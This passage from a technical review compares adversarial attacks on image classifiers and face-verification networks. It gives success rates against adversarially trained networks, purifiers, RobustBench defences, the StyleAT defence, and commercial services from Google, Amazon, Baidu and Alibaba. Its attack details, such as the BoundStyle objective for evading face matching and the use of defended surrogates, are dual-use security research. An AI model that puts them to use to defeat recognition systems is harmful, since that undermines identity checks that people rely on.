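Pan and colleagues made adversarial images using Mixer-B/16 as the surrogate and tested them on four adversarially trained networks, three versions of Inception-v3 and one Inception-ResNet-v2. All four networks come from work published in 2018, so they are old defences. The table gives the error on attacked images. For comparison, the second column gives the error of an ordinary Inception-v3 under the same attacks with the same surrogate, taken from the tests on undefended networks.

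| Attack | Ordinary Inception-v3 | Three defended Inception-v3 networks | Defended Inception-ResNet-v2 | All four defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDATA | 60.6% | 64.9% | 56.5% | 62.8% |
| ACA | 58.6% | 62.3% | 56.9% | 61.0% |
| VENOM | 57.0% | 60.3% | 50.3% | 57.8% |
| DiffAttack | 55.6% | 50.1% | 39.8% | 47.5% |
| DiffAdvMAP | 49.3% | 44.7% | 34.3% | 42.1% |
| cAdv | 35.9% | 34.1% | 24.5% | 31.7% |
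| DI-FGSM (bounded) | 38.3% | 32.5% | 20.5% | 29.5% |
| ReColorAdv | 38.6% | 28.6% | 19.5% | 26.3% |
| PI-FGSM (bounded) | 37.8% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 21.0% |

Adversarial training gave Inception-v3 no visible protection against IDATA, ACA or VENOM, which caused error rates three to four points higher on the defended versions than on the ordinary one. It cut the error from PI-FGSM by 14 points. It also helped against ReColorAdv, perhaps because that attack limits how much each colour can change, which keeps it closer to the small changes used in training. Adversarial training made little difference to cAdv, which can change colours more freely.

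Pan and colleagues do not report the defended networks' error on unaltered images, but the weakest attack, PI-FGSM, gives a rough upper limit. Inception-ResNet-v2 had an error of 12.2% under PI-FGSM, so its error on unaltered images was no higher than that, unless the attack corrected more mistakes than it caused. IDATA therefore succeeded on at least about 50% of the images that this network had labelled correctly. Part of ACA's result may come from images that no longer show the original object, which no defence could correct.

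### Purifiers placed in front of the surrogate

Pan and colleagues also tested four purifiers. They measured the drop in each attack's success from a baseline identical to its white-box success rate on Mixer-B/16, the network used to make the images, so they evidently placed the purifiers in front of that same network. The test therefore shows how much of an edit's effect a purifier removes, not whether the edit transfers to another network.

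The next table covers two of the purifiers. NRP, from 2020, is a network trained to clean images without using a diffusion model.

| Attack | Success without a purifier | Points lost with NRP | Points lost with DiffPure | Success left after DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDATA | 96.4% | 4.9 | 6.8 | 89.6% |
| DiffAdvMAP | 98.9% | 10.9 | 12.4 | 86.5% |
| ACA | 92.5% | 12.4 | 15.8 | 76.7% |
| DiffAttack | 83.1% | 16.6 | 13.9 | 69.2% |
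| VENOM | 82.2% | 13.3 | 13.4 | 68.8% |
| cAdv | 100% | 23.3 | 39.2 | 60.8% |
| PI-FGSM (bounded) | 100% | 42.4 | 41.5 | 58.5% |
| ReColorAdv | 97.8% | 16.5 | 47.8 | 50.0% |
| DI-FGSM (bounded) | 100% | 40.0 | 52.4 | 47.6% |

The diffusion attacks kept most of their effect, and IDATA, which changes only the coarse part of the latent code, lost the least. As expected, the two noise attacks lost about 40 points against NRP, while the two colour attacks lost about 20.

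DiffPure weakened ReColorAdv by 47.8 points and cAdv by 39.2, about as much as it weakened the noise attacks, even though broad changes such as recolouring are supposed to survive purification. One possible reason is that a purifier can defeat an edit without undoing it. If an attack has tuned the colours until the image lies just inside the wrong class, a slight shift in any direction may restore the right label. Colour changes can also follow the texture of a surface and so vary quickly from pixel to pixel.

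The attack success rates measured after DiffPure include any classification errors that the purifier causes by blurring or redrawing details. Since the images from every attack went through the same purifier, this affects the absolute rates more than the ranking of the attacks.

### Stronger and more recent defences

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, lists networks far more robust than those from 2018. Djilani and colleagues tested nine of them, including convolutional networks, transformers and an ensemble, on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They ran 14 black-box attacks: ten pure transfer attacks, two query attacks (Square and SignFlip) and two hybrids (BASES and TREMBA), which start from surrogates and then query the target. In the main tests, the attacks could change each pixel value by at most 4 units. All the attacks were bounded pixel attacks, so the study did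 not test semantic edits. The study's "success rate" is the same measure as the fooling rate in the first section.

Even ordinary adversarial training stopped most of these attacks. LGV, a strong transfer attack, changed the label on 90.1% of images against an undefended ResNet-50 but on 2.9% against one adversarially trained in 2020. TREMBA's success rate fell from 89.6% to 3.6%, and BASES's from 81.1% to 2.8%. Square did best against the defended network, at 16.1%. When Djilani and colleagues raised the limit on pixel changes to 16 units, only Square, SignFlip and TREMBA passed 20% against this kind of defence, and all three query the target.

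The strongest single network, a Swin-L transformer trained with heavy data augmentation and extensive pretraining, limited every transfer attack to a success rate of 1.1% or less and Square to 8.7%. Within this family of defences, larger networks were no harder to fool than smaller ones. An ensemble that ranked second against white-box attacks did worse than expected against black-box ones. Djilani and colleagues suspect that its undefended member made it vulnerable to images made on ordinary surrogates.

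An attacker who suspects a defence can choose a defended surrogate. This raised success against robust targets by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The success rate of BASES on Swin-L, for example, rose from 1.3% to 12.6%. But it lowered success against an undefended ResNet-50 by an average of 35.2 points. Djilani and colleagues compared gradients on 1,000 images and found that those of robust targets had higher cosine similarity with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, as the aligned-gradients explanation predicts. Robust networks may also share features.

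The same mismatch may be why the hue-and-saturation shift transferred so poorly from the robust surrogate used by Fazlija and colleagues.

The rates in *RobustBlack* are far below the 62.8% that IDATA achieved on the defences from 2018, but both the attacks and the defences differ. One result suggests that the defences explain the gap. GA-DMI-FSA, the unrestricted transfer attack that Fazlija and colleagues tested, fooled their robust ResNet-50 on only 3.6% of photographs, about the same rate as LGV and TREMBA against a similar network. However, this was a single attack on unusually easy photographs. Running a diffusion attack against the leading RobustBench networks would settle the question, but neither Pan and colleagues nor Djilani and colleagues did so.

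### Training on edited faces

Adversarial training could cover semantic edits if Δ included them, but making such edits for every training image is slow. Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *STYLEAT*, tackle this for face verification, in which a network F turns two photographs into lists of numbers and accepts them as the same person if the lists are similar enough. They first built a faster attack, BoundStyle, which takes about 8 seconds per image where DiffPrivate, a 2025 diffusion attack on face recognition, takes 79. BoundStyle finds the latent code l of a face in the image generator StyleGAN3 and then looks for the change δ that minimises

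sim(F(G(l + δ)), F(x_e)), with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ β

G is the generator, x_e is a stored photograph of the same person, sim measures similarity, and β limits the size of the edit. The main directions of change included apparent age, lighting and head pose.

Shapira and colleagues measured transfer between seven undefended networks, so their scores don't measure how well any defence works. They divided each attack's success rate on other networks by its success rate on the surrogate and averaged the ratio over all pairs. BoundStyle scored 0.76 on LFW and 0.86 on VGG-Face, two collections of face photographs, compared with 0.43 and 0.68 for DiffPrivate. At 0.76, an attack that fools its surrogate on half of the faces would fool another network on about 38%.

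The defence, StyleAT, fine-tunes a recognition network on clean faces, on faces edited by BoundStyle, and on edited faces with added adversarial noise. For each photograph a, the training penalty is

max(0, sim(n, a) − sim(p, a) + μ)

where p is another photograph of the same person, n is the most similar face of somebody else in the batch, and μ is a margin. The penalty disappears once the person's own photograph is more similar than the stranger's by at least μ. To save time, the training uses three steps of BoundStyle instead of the 30 used in the tests.

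The table gives the share of same-person pairs that a ResNet accepted when the attacker had full access to the model and its defence. The second column comes from a study in which 181 people judged whether two photographs, drawn from both collections, showed the same person.

| Edit | People | LFW, no defence | LFW, StyleAT | VGG-Face, no defence | VGG-Face, StyleAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 85% | 99.1% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
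| BoundStyle, β = 1 | 64.8% | 93.5% | 97.7% | 84.0% | 88.5% |
| BoundStyle, β = 2 | 48.2% | 70.8% | 84.3% | 59.6% | 65.4% |
| BoundStyle, β = 3 | 33.2% | 39.5% | 50.7% | 34.6% | 35.3% |
| DiffPrivate, largest edit | 47.0% | 33.8% | 47.2% | 17.4% | 18.1% |

StyleAT barely reduced clean accuracy. The largest loss, 0.6 points for a second network on VGG-Face, was one pair out of 156. Against a fully informed attacker, StyleAT clearly helped on LFW but helped only a little on VGG-Face. It helped more when the attacker had only the undefended version of the network. Under the largest DiffPrivate edits, for instance, the second network accepted 88.9% of LFW pairs with StyleAT and 38.0% without it. Training each network took about four days on eight graphics processors, after about nine processor-days of preparation.

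The human results make BoundStyle's success harder to interpret. At every setting, the undefended ResNet matched more of the edited faces than people did. Many of the faces it rejected may no longer have looked like the same person, in which case rejecting them was reasonable and they were not adversarial examples. By contrast, people still matched 47% of the faces with the largest DiffPrivate edits, far more than the undefended ResNet did.

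Shapira and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence that training on noise does not protect against semantic edits. Leaving the noise out of StyleAT raised or lowered its accuracy against BoundStyle by only about one point, but lowered its accuracy against DiffPrivate by up to 9.3 points. Another defence, which trains on faces with small adversarial patches, helped against DiffPrivate, but against the largest BoundStyle edits it left networks up to 6 points less accurate than undefended ones.

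DiffPure had a similarly uneven effect. It raised accuracy against DiffPrivate by up to 36.6 points and lowered it against BoundStyle by up to 6. Shapira and colleagues suggest that DiffPure works when an attack relies on latent diffusion. But Pan and colleagues found that DiffPure removed little of the effect of five other diffusion attacks, which is evidence against a general rule. A likelier explanation is that DiffPure removes fine noise, and that DiffPrivate adds more of it than BoundStyle does. DiffPrivate's changes extend to frequencies about twice as high, and simple filters such as JPEG compression weaken it a good deal but hardly affect BoundStyle.

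### Results on commercial services

The earliest of the three commercial tests used pixel changes. Liu and colleagues submitted images to Clarifai, an image-labelling company whose training data and networks they did not know. Clarifai gave reasonable labels to all 100 original photographs but mislabelled most of the untargeted adversarial images. The researchers also submitted images made to produce a chosen wrong label. Clarifai returned labels unrelated to the true one for 57% of those made on VGG-16 and 76% of those made on four networks together, but it returned something close to the chosen label for only 2% and 18%, respectively. The researchers judged success by eye, and the typical change was large, at about 23 to 31 units per pixel value.

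Qiu and colleagues used semantic edits, mainly of facial expression and hair colour, to make one person's photograph pass as another's on the face-verification services of Face++ and AliYun. They report a success rate of 67.7% on one platform without any queries during the attack. This high rate cannot be credited to a smile or a new hair colour alone. Their method, SemanticAdv, blends the features of the original and edited faces in different proportions at each position, so it can change far more than the chosen attribute.

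The largest test, *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022), again used only pixel changes. The researchers combined nine attacks with different surrogates and training methods to make 36,000 images for each of two tasks, then sent them to the public services of Google, Amazon (AWS), Baidu and Alibaba (Aliyun). The table gives the average share of wrong answers over all settings with ResNet surrogates. Google's service did not classify gender.

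| Service | Objects mislabelled | Women labelled as men | Men labelled as women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | – | – |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 6.9% | 11.7% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 8.2% | 4.9% |

These averages are what an attacker could expect from picking one of the nine attacks at random. Several of the attacks are designed to find the smallest change that fools the surrogate, and such changes transfer poorly. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, did about 7 points better on object labels than the version that repeats the step many times. The repeated version may have overfitted to the surrogate, as it did in the laboratory benchmark described earlier. Each rate may also include errors the classifier would have made on the unmodified images, because the calculation counts every wrong answer.

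Qiu and colleagues attacked face verification, while the two pixel studies dealt mostly with object labels. All three also counted success differently, so their results do not show whether semantic edits fool commercial services more often than noise does.

### What laboratory transfer leaves out

In most laboratory tests, the surrogate and the target choose from the same 1,000 labels and return one answer. Commercial services have their own, much larger sets of labels and return several for each image. Mao and colleagues report that AWS labelled a baseball photograph "Sports" with 91.7% confidence, "Sphere" with 86.7% and "Baseball" with 78.9%. A test that scored only the top label would count this as a mistake, although nobody had attacked the image.

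They therefore drew up a list M_c of acceptable answers for each class c, using the service's responses to clean photographs. An attacked image counts as correctly labelled if the service returns at least one label l with a confidence s such that

l is in M_c and s > σ

Mao and colleagues set the threshold σ at 50% for AWS and Google and at 10% for Baidu and Aliyun, whose confidence scores tend to be lower. Suppose an attack reduces "Baseball" to 45% and leaves "Sports" at 90%. If only "Baseball" is on the list, the attack succeeds at a threshold of 50% and fails at 10%. If "Sports" is also on the list, the attack fails at both. The list can also omit a correct answer that the service never returned for a clean photograph, which would inflate the success rate. For these reasons, they warn readers against using their results to rank the services.

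In face verification, a stricter match threshold makes it harder to pass as somebody else, the aim in the test by Qiu and colleagues. It also makes it easier to avoid being matched with one's own photograph, the aim of BoundStyle. Success rates measured at one threshold may therefore overstate one danger and understate the other for a company that uses a different threshold.

Services may also crop, resize or compress a picture before classifying it. According to Djilani and colleagues, a 2023 study by Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini found that such processing made attacks that ignored it about seven times less effective, but that attackers could easily overcome this by accounting for it. Processing should weaken broad edits less. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, simple filters raised a network's accuracy by up to 31.5 points against DiffPrivate but by no more than 6 against BoundStyle.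 Laboratory comparisons without this processing may therefore understate how well semantic edits work relative to noise.

A company can replace or retrain its classifier at any time, whereas a downloaded network stays the same. Mao and colleagues cite Amazon's statement that its service continues to learn from new data. The newest of the three commercial tests dates from 2022, before the diffusion attacks described above, so the success rates in these tests are not estimates for the services on sale in 2026.
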